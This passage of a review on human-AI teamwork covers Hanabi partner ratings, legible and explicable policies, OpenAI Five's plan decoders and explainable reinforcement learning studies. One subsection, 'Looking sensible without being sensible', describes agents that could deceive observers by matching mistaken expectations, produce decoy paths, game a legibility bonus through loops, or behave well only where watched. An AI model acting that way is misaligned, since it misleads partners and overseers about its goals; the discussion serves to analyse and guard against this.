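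But most clicks after a discard, and more than half of those after a played card, were for something else. Some of those moves were probably subtler mistakes, and others may have been sensible moves that the person misread, but the clicks don't distinguish between the two.

The researchers also estimated that an agent's teamwork rating falls by 9 points, a quarter of the scale, if it discards known playable cards 1% more often. The evidence for this estimate is weak. Apart from the random bot, the agents made such discards on between 0 and 0.5% of their turns, so the data cover only half of the 1% in the claim. The fitted line drops by 4.5 points over that range. Extending the line to the random bot, which made these discards on 4.1% of its turns, gives a predicted loss of 37 points on a 35-point scale. When the researchers included the random bot in the calculation, the drop for each 1%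 shrank from 9 points to 2.5.

Nor does the correlation show that the discards caused the low ratings. HolmesBot and SmartBot made the most of them among the non-random agents, but they differ from the Off-Belief agents in many other ways. Other-Play made them on about 0.1% of its turns, the same as two of the Off-Belief agents, and people still rated it lower. The discards were also too rare for most people to have seen many. If an agent takes about 30 turns in a game, a rate of 0.5% means one such discard in every six or seven games, and participants rated each agent after four. (The rates come from AI-only games, so they may have been higher with people.)

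The paper suggests that Other-Play and Any-Play got lower ratings because they played cards known to be unplayable. They did this on 1.2% of their turns, but two of the Off-Belief agents did it on 1.0%. The difference is hardly large enough to explain the ratings.

People react badly to visibly irrational moves, but nobody knows how much each one lowers their opinion of the agent. To find out, researchers could make a well-liked agent discard playable cards at several fixed rates, leaving everything else about it the same.

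### Learned partners that people liked

People have thought well of partners trained by machine learning in some other games. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams race to take each other's flag. Thirty agents learned together, with changing teammates and opponents, on a new computer-generated map each game. The researchers then randomly mixed 40 people who had experience of such games with the agents, as teammates and opponents. Players didn't know who was an agent and couldn't talk to each other.

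The agents won more often than the people did. DeepMind (2019), the company that built them, also reported that survey participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. It gave no figures, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

Skill may account for much of it. The agents hit 80% of the opponents they aimed at, compared with 48% for people, and reacted in about half the time. As in Dota 2, and unlike in Hanabi, a skilled teammate is useful even to someone who can't tell what the teammate is planning. Players also weren't allowed to talk, which removed one of the main advantages human teammates normally have.

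An agent's apparent intentions matter too, at least when the players' interests conflict. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used a game called Coins, in which two players of different colours pick up coins in a small room. In the basic version, a player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Both do best overall if they stick to their own colour, though each is tempted to take the other's coins.

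The researchers trained selfish agents, which learned from their own reward alone, and prosocial agents, which also learned from their partner's reward. They made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones. Participants rated how warm and well-intentioned each agent seemed, and how competent and intelligent. Psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on warmth and competence.

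In the first study, 101 people played with all four agents and said which they preferred. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, their ratings of warmth and competence predicted these preferences better than their scores did (0.44 against 0.36). In the third study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The ratings again predicted the choice better than the score did (0.24 against 0.10). This choice is stronger evidence of preference than a questionnaire answer, because participants had to play the round they chose and their points were worth money.

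People were much more likely to play again with an agent that seemed warm, whereas perceived competence made no significant difference to this choice. In the two studies that asked for stated preferences, people even leaned slightly towards agents that seemed less competent. McKee and colleagues hadn't expected this and leave the explanation open. Part of the reason may be that a skilled selfish agent takes more of a player's coins, while a clumsy one is easier to steal from. One participant admitted stealing coins from an erratic partner "because it was easy". We shouldn't expect the same preference in Hanabi, where a partner's mistakes lower both players' score.

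### Understanding, liking and trusting

The selfish agents in Coins were easy to understand because they took whatever coins they could reach, but one participant wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards one of them. A partner can understand what an agent is doing without liking it enough to want another game.

The reverse also happens. Sheever was touched when OpenAI Five's hero died for hers, although her account of why it did so may well have been wrong. Trust, meaning a willingness to rely on the agent, is different again. Some people who had studied the robot HERB trusted their predictions enough to stand within reach of its arm. In a separate test of the Capture the Flag agents, two professional game testers spent six hours studying the agents' preferred routes on one map. They came to understand the agents well enough to beat them consistently on that map by avoiding those routes.

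Questionnaires tend to obscure these differences. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires for judging a partner, tested in three studies with 409 people. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner's abilities, such as whether it made its aims clear and responded to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, divided into the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own.

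In one of the studies, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. These are some of their average answers, from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree):

| Statement | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner made clear what it wanted to achieve | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| It was predictable how the partner would react | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
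| The partner was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| The partner and I were a team | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| I supported the partner | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The rule-based agent came very close to the human partner. The learned agent did badly, but it had trained only with the rule-based agent, so its result is weak evidence about learned agents in general. Before the students answered, the researchers told them whether each partner had been a person or a machine. This may have affected the ratings of the human partner, but it can't explain the gap between the two machines.

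Answers to the 14 statements about cooperativity correlated so closely that Attig and colleagues treat them as measuring one thing. This makes the scale consistent, but the total score can't be used to distinguish a partner who is hard to read from one who is unreliable. Perhaps the two traits usually occur together, or perhaps a general impression of the partner influences every answer, as seems to have happened in the tea experiment, where people called the robot's most helpful motion predictable.

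The last row of the table shows another problem. People gave themselves high marks whoever they played with, so the learned agent averaged 3.3 across all nine teaming statements, even though the three about its own contribution averaged only 2.4. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the three parts separately. They also advise asking people about each partner straight after playing with it, and testing the statements first to find any that don't fit the task. In Hanabi, for example, it makes little sense to ask whether someone put aside their own goals, because both players have the same goal.

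The other two studies, of 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot and 133 users of Tesla's trip planner, suggest that the cooperativity scale also works outside games. But Attig and colleagues have not yet tested whether either scale is related to how well a team performs.

None of these questionnaires tests understanding directly. An experimenter could do so by pausing a Hanabi game, asking the player what the agent will do next, and checking the prediction against the agent's policy. To measure trust, the experimenter could compare how often people follow the agent's good hints with how often they follow its bad ones. The choice between playing again and playing alone already measures liking. With all three measures, researchers could find out whether the experts in the 2021 experiment misread the Other-Play agent or read it correctly and thought it played badly.

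### Should only the score count?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring the ratings. A team exists to get something done, and the score measures how well it did that. A patient would want the surgical team with the best results, even if the surgeon found the robot irritating. People may also rate a partner highly for bad reasons, such as being easy to take coins from. McKee and colleagues want researchers to measure preferences routinely, but they caution that preferences are "not a panacea" and that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. For example, an agent trained to earn high ratings might learn to please its partner at the expense of the task.

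The trouble with this argument is that it takes the partner's cooperation for granted. Participants in an experiment usually finish their games because they have agreed to, but someone at work can often switch the agent off. Suppose that a team scores *s* with an agent, that a share *q* of people stop using it, and that these people then score *f* without it. The average over everyone is

(1 − *q*)*s* + *qf*

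Suppose people score 12 without an agent. One agent raises the score to 20, but 40% of people stop using it, so the average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.8. A second agent raises the score only to 18, but just 5% of people stop using it, so the average is 17.7. The first agent gives the higher average only if fewer than about 29% of people stop using it.

On this view, ratings are useful because they may predict who will give up. Some evidence supports this: people in the 2021 experiment stopped trying to work with an agent they disliked, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that the experts did so more often. But the longest of these experiments took a couple of hours, so none shows whether low ratings lead people to abandon an agent over weeks or months. The partner's experience also matters for its own sake. One participant said the stress of the learned agent's bad play had caused a headache,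 which is tolerable for an afternoon but not in a daily job.

When two agents score about the same, as they did on average in 2021, people might as well have the partner they prefer. The choice is harder for Player A, who scored 70 with the agent they disliked and 35 with the other. If that gap persisted over many games, it would be a strong reason to keep the disliked agent and try to make its moves easier to follow.

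## Legible policies: choosing actions that reveal the goal

An agent can fit in well with people and still leave them guessing about what it is doing. Dragan's formulas address this problem for a single reach, where the robot can plan its whole path before it moves. An agent in a game or a kitchen makes many separate decisions, and a slip or a partner's move may put it somewhere it hadn't planned to be. It therefore needs a legible policy, one that gives a goal-revealing action for every situation it might get into.

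The order of actions can reveal a goal too. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) gives the example of two people assembling a cabinet with drawers. If one person first collects all the pieces for the frame, the other can see what the first is building and start on the drawers. If the first person instead fetched each piece only when needed, the goal would become clear much later.

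### From values to a legible policy

In *Guess what I'm doing* (2022), Faria, Melo and Paiva extended legibility to Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. Their method has four steps:

1. The designers list the possible goals and write a reward for each.
2. For each goal *n*, the program calculates *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then pursues that goal as well as possible. If an action can turn out in several ways, *Q* averages over them.
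3. It gives each action a legible reward, which compares the action's value for the true goal *g* with its value for all the goals on the list.
4. It finds the policy with the highest expected total of legible reward over time, discounted as usual.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write the legible reward as

*r*(*s*, *a*) = exp(β*Q*_g(*s*, *a*)) / ∑ₙ exp(β*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*))

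The number β sets how strongly a difference in value counts as evidence. With two goals, an action that is equally good for both scores 0.5, and one that makes sense only for the true goal scores nearly 1.

In this invented grid, S is the start, A and B are the possible goals, and # marks a wall:

```
.  A  .  .  .  B
.  #  #  .  #  #
.  #  #  .  #  #
.  #  #  .  #  #
.  .  .  S  #  #
```

The agent is heading for A. β is 1, and each move subtracts 1 point, so *Q* is minus the number of moves needed. The direct route goes up the middle and then left, which takes six moves, but the first four would be just as good for reaching B. The detour goes left along the bottom row, up the side and right to A, which takes eight. After its second move on the detour, the agent is six moves from A and eight from B, so that move earns 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88.

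| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Detour | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The detour reveals the goal three moves sooner but takes two extra moves. A legible route isn't always longer, though. If the agent started in the bottom-left corner of this grid, every move on its shortest route to A would earn 0.98.

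In this example, if the legible reward stops when the agent reaches A, the agent can earn more by pacing up and down the left-hand passage, where every move is worth 0.98. Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to guarantee that an agent trained this way will reach its goal. Designers have to make finishing worthwhile, for instance by keeping some of the task reward.

### Planning for an observer

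The legible reward depends only on the current situation and action. It therefore takes little computation, but real observers remember what they have seen. Suppose an agent on a straight line is two cells from A and eight from B, and steps towards B. It is now three cells from A and seven from B, so the formula still gives A a probability of 0.98, although most people would take the step as a sign that the agent is leaving A.

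*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes an earlier method by Miura and Zilberstein that builds the observer's beliefs into the agent's own. The planner must then treat each combination of position and belief as a separate situation. If it rounds the observer's belief in A to the nearest percentage point, the 16 open cells in the invented grid become 1,616 situations, and adding more goals multiplies that number again.

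A planner that explicitly models an observer can also account for what that observer can see. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a maze with three possible goals, where the observer can see only one row of cells. Crossing that row on the left strongly suggests the left-hand goal. The agent may revisit a visible cell to strengthen the observer's belief, and its route depends on how likely the observer is to notice it there. The observers are simulated, so their beliefs are those the planner's model predicts.

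A route chosen to reveal the goal can reveal it later than the direct route would if it is planned for the wrong observer. Suppose a partner starts walking to A once they are 80% sure that A is the agent's goal. If they consider only A and B, they start after the agent's second move on the detour and after its fifth on the direct route, so the detour saves three moves. But suppose they also suspect that the agent may be doing something else, with the same small weight of 0.05 as in the earlier example based on Sreedharan and colleagues' work. Because the detour is inefficient, their confidence in A never rises above about 72% while the agent is on its way, and they start only when it arrives, after move eight. On the direct route they are 84% sure after move five and start then, so the detour delays this partner by three moves.

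### Adding legibility to the reward

Liu and colleagues keep the task reward and add a bonus for informative actions. The leader, the agent that knows the goal, estimates what its partner believes before and after each action. The modified reward is

*r*′ = *r* + β(*D*_before − *D*_after)

*D* measures how far the partner's belief is from the truth, and β now sets the size of the bonus. A workable choice for *D* is −ln *b*, where *b* is the probability the partner gives the true goal. (The paper writes the divergence the other way round, which would make it infinite whenever the partner had any doubt.)

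With four possible exits and no clues, *D* starts at ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and falls to zero once the partner is certain. Discounting makes an earlier fall worth more. If γ is 0.9, removing all doubt on the third move is worth 1.12 before multiplying by β, compared with 0.48 on the eleventh.

The method was tested in a maze where a simulated leader and follower had to meet at one of four exits, and only the leader knew which one. Without the bonus, the follower identified the right exit less than 70% of the time and needed nearly half the journey to do it. As β rose, accuracy approached 100% and the time needed fell by almost half.

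With β at 0.01, the team earned an average reward of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best of five methods that used neither the bonus nor any inference about goals. Raising β to 0.1 helped the follower understand the leader even better, but the reward dropped sharply, probably because the leader put too much effort into signalling. The gains were modest in the fairer comparison, where only the bonus differed. With one learning algorithm, the success rate rose from 15% to 20%.

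The follower's near-perfect accuracy may also reflect a private code with its leader, like those agents develop in self-play. After each game, the follower learned the true exit and updated how it read the leader's path, so such a code could have formed. A leader might take two steps left to mean the top exit, and the bonus would reward this as long as its own follower understood. Liu and colleagues did not pair leaders with unfamiliar followers or with people, which would have tested for such codes.

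Designers can instead adjust the values that an agent has already learned. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, add a term to each action's value:

*Q*_leg = *Q* + α ln *P*(true policy | action, situation)

The candidates in this formula are whole policies instead of places to reach, so it also works for an agent with no final destination. They trained four policies to walk through tunnels, each preferring cells of a different colour. The legible versions avoided colours that another policy would have preferred. These are the results of their numerical tests, again without people:

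| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility score | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle | 99% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 87% |

Most of the gain in legibility comes by α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 5 adds only 0.03 to the score, while failures rise from 5% to 13%. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, reports no downside to moderate settings, but in this table failures are more frequent even at the lowest one.

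The method assumes that the observer's model has the same structure as the agent's, hence the "mirror" in the name. A person who doesn't know that some policies prefer blue cells will learn nothing when the agent avoids them. The 2022 paper lets designers give the observer different assumptions about rewards, but they still have to find out what those assumptions are.

### Penalising moves that look like mistakes

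A partner who knows the goal may still think that the agent is pursuing it badly. The remedy in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) is to choose the plan with the lowest value of

cost of the plan + λ × distance from the plan the person expects

Suppose a robot's best route has a penalty of 10 and is 3 units away from what the person expects, while the expected route has a penalty of 12. If each unit of distance adds λ to the penalty, the robot switches to the expected route when 10 + 3λ is more than 12, which happens when λ is above two-thirds.

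The planner needs a model of how the person understands the task. Designers can also use people's judgements to learn a measure of how far a plan departs from expected behaviour. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) did this for a simulated car and a physical delivery robot. In user studies of both, the resulting plans scored higher on explicability than optimal plans.

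If the agent's model of what people expect is wrong, the agent gives up reward to meet an expectation nobody has. A model that was right at first can also go out of date. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) points out that the standard method assumes a fixed human model, although people revise their expectations as they watch. Someone who has seen a robot take the long way round a wall may work out why and expect it next time. A robot with a fixed model would keep avoiding that route.

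For Hanabi, Siu and colleagues suggest a simpler penalty, which would subtract reward during training for obvious errors, such as discarding a card the agent knows is playable. Designers would need to know little about the partner, only that people judge a move by its immediate result. Siu and colleagues admit that the penalty would also discourage good moves that look bad at first, like AlphaGo's move 37. For a cooperative agent, they recommend either training out such moves or explaining them to the partner beforehand. They did not train an agent with this penalty, so its effect on scores and ratings is unknown.

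The penalty makes most sense for moves that look bad and usually are. An agent that stops throwing away playable cards will probably score higher. When an odd-looking move is better, the penalty steers the agent away from it, and designers need to know how much the partner's confusion would have lowered the team's score.

### When revealing the goal early pays

Revealing the goal early helps when the partner has a lot left to do after learning it, as the invented grid illustrates. A partner who also has to reach A starts walking after move five if the agent takes the direct route and after move two if it takes the detour. If the partner's walk takes *w* moves, the pair finishes after the larger of 6 and 5 + *w* moves on the direct route, and the larger of 8 and 2 + *w* on the detour. With a walk of one move, the detour makes the pair finish two moves later. With three moves it makes no difference,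 and with six or more it saves three moves.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar maze in which the leader's shortest route leaves the follower unsure between two exits for five steps. If the leader takes a longer route, the pair's total falls from 18 moves to 16, because the follower no longer has to trail behind.

Faria and colleagues tested the trade-off with simulated leaders and followers. In a foraging game, both agents had to stand beside an item of food to pick it up. Only the leader knew which of six items came next, so the follower had to infer it from the leader's moves. They ran 250 simulations for each type of leader on each of seven grids. On the 5×5 and 8×8 grids, a legible leader made little difference to the team's time, and the follower recognised each item up to a step sooner. On the five larger grids, from 10×10 upwards, the legible leader's team finished in significantly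 fewer steps, and the follower recognised each item between 8 and 17 steps sooner.

The pattern reversed when the targets could run away. Two hunters had to catch seven prey in an agreed order, which again only the leader knew. On a 10×10 grid, the team with a legible leader took about 90 steps, and the team with an ordinary leader took about 113. On a 15×15 grid, the legible leader's follower still recognised the next prey sooner, but both teams took about 135 steps. On a 20×20 grid, the legible leader had no clear advantage in recognition time or steps. Faria and colleagues suggest that the ordinary leader's direct pursuit gave the prey less chance to gather. The situation can get worse while a legible leader spends time signalling.

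They propose that an agent could signal while the prey are spread out and switch to direct pursuit when they start to cluster. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a robot policy that can produce either legible or predictable motion, depending on a style input. Such a policy could make switching easier, but the system would still need a way to determine when the partner needs a signal. In Dota 2, a hero about to leave a lane might signal this to a teammate who is planning an attack, but go straight to the fight if the teammate is dead.

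### Looking sensible without being sensible

If training rewards an agent for looking sensible, it may learn only to look sensible. The seriousness of this danger depends on what earns the reward. Liu and colleagues' bonus goes up when the observer's belief shifts toward the agent's true goal, so misleading the observer about the goal lowers it. A penalty for unexpected plans offers no such protection, because an agent could deceive people by conforming to their mistaken expectations, as the 2016 work on explicability acknowledges.

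Whether a legibility bonus protects the observer from being misled depends on the designers. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* uses the same model of the observer to produce both a path that reveals the goal and a path that suggests a decoy. The only difference is which goal the planner is set to make the observer believe in.

An agent can also collect the bonus without helping anyone. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports that agents rewarded directly for handing things to each other could learn to pass them back and forth without making progress on the task. Its method instead rewards actions that make a useful response from a teammate more likely. Liu and colleagues try to rule out loops by requiring the observer to hold the same belief whenever the agent returns to the same place, so that gains and losses cancel. With discounting, they don't quite cancel. If γ is 0.9, an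 agent that gains 1 point of bonus and loses it on the next move is still 0.1 ahead. The penalty for moving will usually outweigh this, but if a person forgets what they saw, the agent could keep collecting the bonus by informing them again.

Limited visibility makes the problem worse. In the maze where the observer sees only one row, an agent rewarded for meeting expectations would need to behave as expected only in that row. Designers can reduce the risk by scoring task performance separately, including in the unobserved parts, and by checking partners' predictions against what the agent does. An agent that only looks sensible should do badly on one of these tests, unless its partners have learned to predict its mistakes.

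## Sharing plans and giving explanations during play

A legible policy reveals the agent's goal through its moves, which sometimes means taking a longer route. Designers can also leave the moves unchanged and give the partner extra information, such as where the agent is going or why it did something. The agent then plays as well as before, but the information helps only if it is accurate and the partner has time to absorb it.

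### Reading OpenAI Five's memory

OpenAI Five has a memory, a long list of numbers that its network updates at every step, but no list of plans that engineers could show to a teammate. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small additional networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from this memory. The decoders predict, for example, which enemy building a hero will attack, where on the map it will go and whether it is about to kill or die.

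Training a decoder requires labels, meaning the right answers to learn from. OpenAI Five trained on slices of play only 34 seconds long, so a decoder usually couldn't see whether a tower fell a minute later. Raiman and colleagues therefore used a label that starts at 1 just before the event and shrinks with each step further back in time:

*y*ₜ = max(*x*ₜ, γ*y*ₜ₊₁)

Here *x*ₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The agent takes about 7.5 steps a second, so the label is about 0.78 half a minute before the event, 0.61 a minute before and 0.47 a minute and a half before. If the event lies beyond the end of the slice, the program discounts back from the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice. Suppose a tower will fall 60 seconds after the start of a 34-second slice. The slice ends 26 seconds before the fall, when a good decoder gives about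 0.8. Discounting this over 34 seconds gives the correct label for the start, about 0.6. The network that predicted OpenAI Five's chance of winning learned in a similar way.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games and found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Decoders for later versions of the agent recognised coming attacks earlier. For the two games against OG, the researchers drew the predictions on the game's map. A red line linked a hero to any building it was predicted to attack within a minute, and a green line linked it to its predicted position at the end of that minute. In the first game, red lines pointed to the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, a line pointed to a tower on the edge of OG's base but vanished when an OG hero came to defend it.

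The decoders show that the memory contains information about what will happen next, but this information may not always be a plan. The memory also reflects the current state of the game, and a good commentator could often guess the next tower from the heroes' positions. The decoders also predicted the enemy's attacks, which the agent could expect but not plan. Raiman and colleagues could have measured how much the memory adds by training similar networks on the visible situation alone, but they report no such comparison.

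Whether a line shows a plan or a forecast matters to a teammate mainly when the outcome depends on what the teammate does. The decoders learned from games in which every player on the team was a copy of the agent. The prediction shown by a red line to a tower may therefore depend on the other four heroes joining the attack, and a person who stays away to see what happens could make it fail.

Raiman and colleagues report that the agents in the cooperative match at the 2019 Finals could communicate parts of their plans to their human teammates. They say that this "enabled potential collaboration" but report no controlled test of whether it helped. OpenAI could have had people play some games with the lines showing these plans and some without, and compared how often they joined the agents' attacks in time. The lines also show only where a hero is going, so Sheever could have learned from a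 green line that Viper was coming to her, but not whether it had any opinion of her judgement.

### Commands in both directions

People can read the lines on the map but can't reply to them. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which people and agents send each other plans. The system was built in Honor of Kings, a game much like Dota 2, where players already signal to teammates by dragging a button onto a small map.

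A command in this system consists of a place, a task and a time limit, such as going to the dragon and attacking it until it is dead. The system works in rounds of 20 seconds, which was long enough for people to complete about 80% of such plans:

1. The program translates people's signals into commands, using a map divided into 144 squares. A network that has learned from human players' commands proposes one for each agent.
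2. The program sends the commands to the whole team.
3. Another network, the selector, estimates how valuable each command would be for a given agent and chooses the best.
4. The agent follows that command until the next round.

The network that controls the hero learned by self-play, with the game's usual rewards plus a bonus for each step towards the commanded place. It uses only the place from a person's command, because Gao and colleagues thought it would be impractical to design a reward for every possible task. Once the agent arrives, it does whatever it has learned is best. Someone who calls for an attack on the dragon will presumably get one if the attack is worthwhile, but may otherwise see the agent arrive and do something else.

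Thirty experienced players tested the agents, half of them from the top 1% of players and half from the top 30%. They didn't know which type of agent they had on their team. One type ignored all commands from others, another followed a command chosen at random, and the third used the selector. The opponents were always five agents of the first type. These are the percentages of games that the mixed teams won:

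| Team | Agents that ignore commands | Agents that follow random commands | Agents with the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top-1% player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

The teams did worse as people replaced agents, because the agents were individually stronger. But among teams with the same number of people, the selector raised the win rate by 10 to 14 percentage points. Agents that followed random commands did worse than agents that ignored them, so a communication channel can hurt a team if its agents can't tell good suggestions from bad ones.

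The top players also acted on 78.5% of the commands from agents with the selector, 74.9% of one another's commands, and only 35.7% of those from agents that chose at random. Participants gave the agents with the selector the highest overall ratings.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from people understanding the agents better, because the agents that ignored commands didn't send any either. The comparison therefore combines the benefits of agents responding to people and of people knowing the agents' plans. Gao and colleagues could have separated these by testing some agents that send commands but ignore the replies, and others that obey commands but send none.

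### Answers, reward bars and clips

A partner who knows where a hero is going may still wonder why. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to answer "why" and "why not" questions about an agent in StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies. The designers first draw a diagram of what affects what. For example, building supply depots allows a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. As the agent trains, the program learns how strong each effect is.

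The program answers "why" questions by following the arrows in the diagram from the action to the reward. If the chain is long, it mentions only the first and last links. It answers "why not" questions by comparing two chains. In one example, the agent has one supply depot, and the best number according to the learned equations is three. When asked why the agent didn't build barracks, the program answers that supply depots are more desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. Dotabuff's explanation of the instant buybacks also follows a chain, from a quick revival to more experience and stronger attacks.

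Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups. After watching clips of the agent, with or without explanations, participants predicted its next action in eight new clips. They got 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know", so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. The group without explanations averaged 8.53. The group given simpler explanations, which named only the quantity an action was likely to increase, averaged 8.97, and the group given causal answers averaged 10.90. This last group scored significantly higher than both of the others, but the causal answers did not significantly increase trust in the agent.

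These answers come from a simplified model of the game, not from the agent's network. The model predicted the agent's action about 95% of the time in this reduced version of StarCraft, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, so a plausible answer about the robot would often have justified an action it wasn't going to take.

On a team, one agent may make a move because of what another agent is doing. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes explanations that cover several agents and distinguish what is certain to happen next from what might happen. Users answered more prediction questions correctly with these than with explanations that described each agent separately.

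Designers can also show how the agent values its options. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent to predict each type of reward separately, so that the total value of an action is a sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*)

A display shows each part of the agent's expected reward as a bar. Suppose the agent expects one attack to earn 90 points for destroying an enemy fort and lose 30 for damage to friends, and another to earn 55 and lose 5. It prefers the first by 60 to 50, and the bars show that it accepts more damage to its friends in exchange for the fort. Engineers might have used such bars to see which of OpenAI Five's rewards favoured a buyback, though they would first have had to train it to predict each reward separately.

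A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. To make one, Anderson and colleagues changed one property of an object at a time, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy. The more this changed the predicted value, the more brightly they coloured the object.

Researchers showed 124 people the bars, the maps, both or neither while the agent made 14 decisions about what to attack. People who saw both described how the agent worked significantly better than people who saw neither. The bars also helped eight participants notice a flaw in the agent, which predicted large penalties for attacking its own side even though it never did so if it had another option. During training, it had sometimes made such attacks at random while exploring, and its predictions still included that risk.

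Better descriptions didn't always lead to better predictions. Before each decision, participants guessed what the agent would attack, using what they had learned from earlier decisions. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. On one of these, a participant with no displays correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both displays tried to take everything into account and guessed wrong.

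The evidence for saliency maps on their own is weak. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from maps and from plain screenshots. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use the maps and found their conclusions often subjective and impossible to refute. A bright patch around a ghost may suggest that the agent is avoiding the ghost, but checking this requires moving the ghost and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, not to explain behaviour.

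Another option is to show people a few well-chosen clips before they rely on the agent. The method that Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed chooses situations where the agent's decision matters most. It measures importance as

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

which is the difference in value between the best and worst actions in situation *s*. If the best action is worth 50 points and the worst 48, a mistake barely matters. If the worst is worth 5, the situation is a good candidate for a clip.

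In the first of two experiments, 40 people watched clips of two Pac-Man agents and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. They chose correctly more often with the selected clips than with random clips or clips from the start of a game. The opening clips were especially misleading when the best agent faced the worst. Amir and Amir think this was because the best agent took more risks early on. One participant expected its game to end first because of its "risky turns". In the second experiment, a version of the selection method that avoided similar clips helped people with the hardest comparison, between two agents of nearly equal skill.

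The experiments tested only whether participants could choose the better agent, which is a different task from predicting an agent's next move. The method also relies on the agent's own estimates of value. A poorly trained agent may fail to identify a dangerous situation, and its clips would then omit a situation that a partner needs to see.

### Feeling that one understands

People often can't tell whether an explanation has helped them. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested this with a nearly direct measure of legibility. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw situations from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision and were asked which goal it was pursuing.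 Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Its next action, described in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The video probably worked best because it showed what the agent did over many steps. An accurate description of the next action can reveal little about the agent's goal, because an agent trying to eat dots and one trying to survive may both turn left. The expected rewards mainly helped identify the agent that was trying to lose a life, since only its expected rewards were negative. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

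Participants were often overconfident. More confident answers were more likely to be right with the video, but less likely to be right with the description of the next action. How well participants thought they understood each type of explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

People's confidence and sense of understanding can also lag behind their accuracy. In the StarCraft experiment, people who received causal answers made better predictions but were not significantly more likely to say that they understood the agent. In one of Amir and Amir's comparisons, people chose the better agent more often with the selected clips than with random ones, yet were no more confident. Ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that an explanation method works. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, strongly agreed that diagrams of cause and effect had helped them understand what the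 agents were doing, but their agreement doesn't show that the diagrams improved their understanding.

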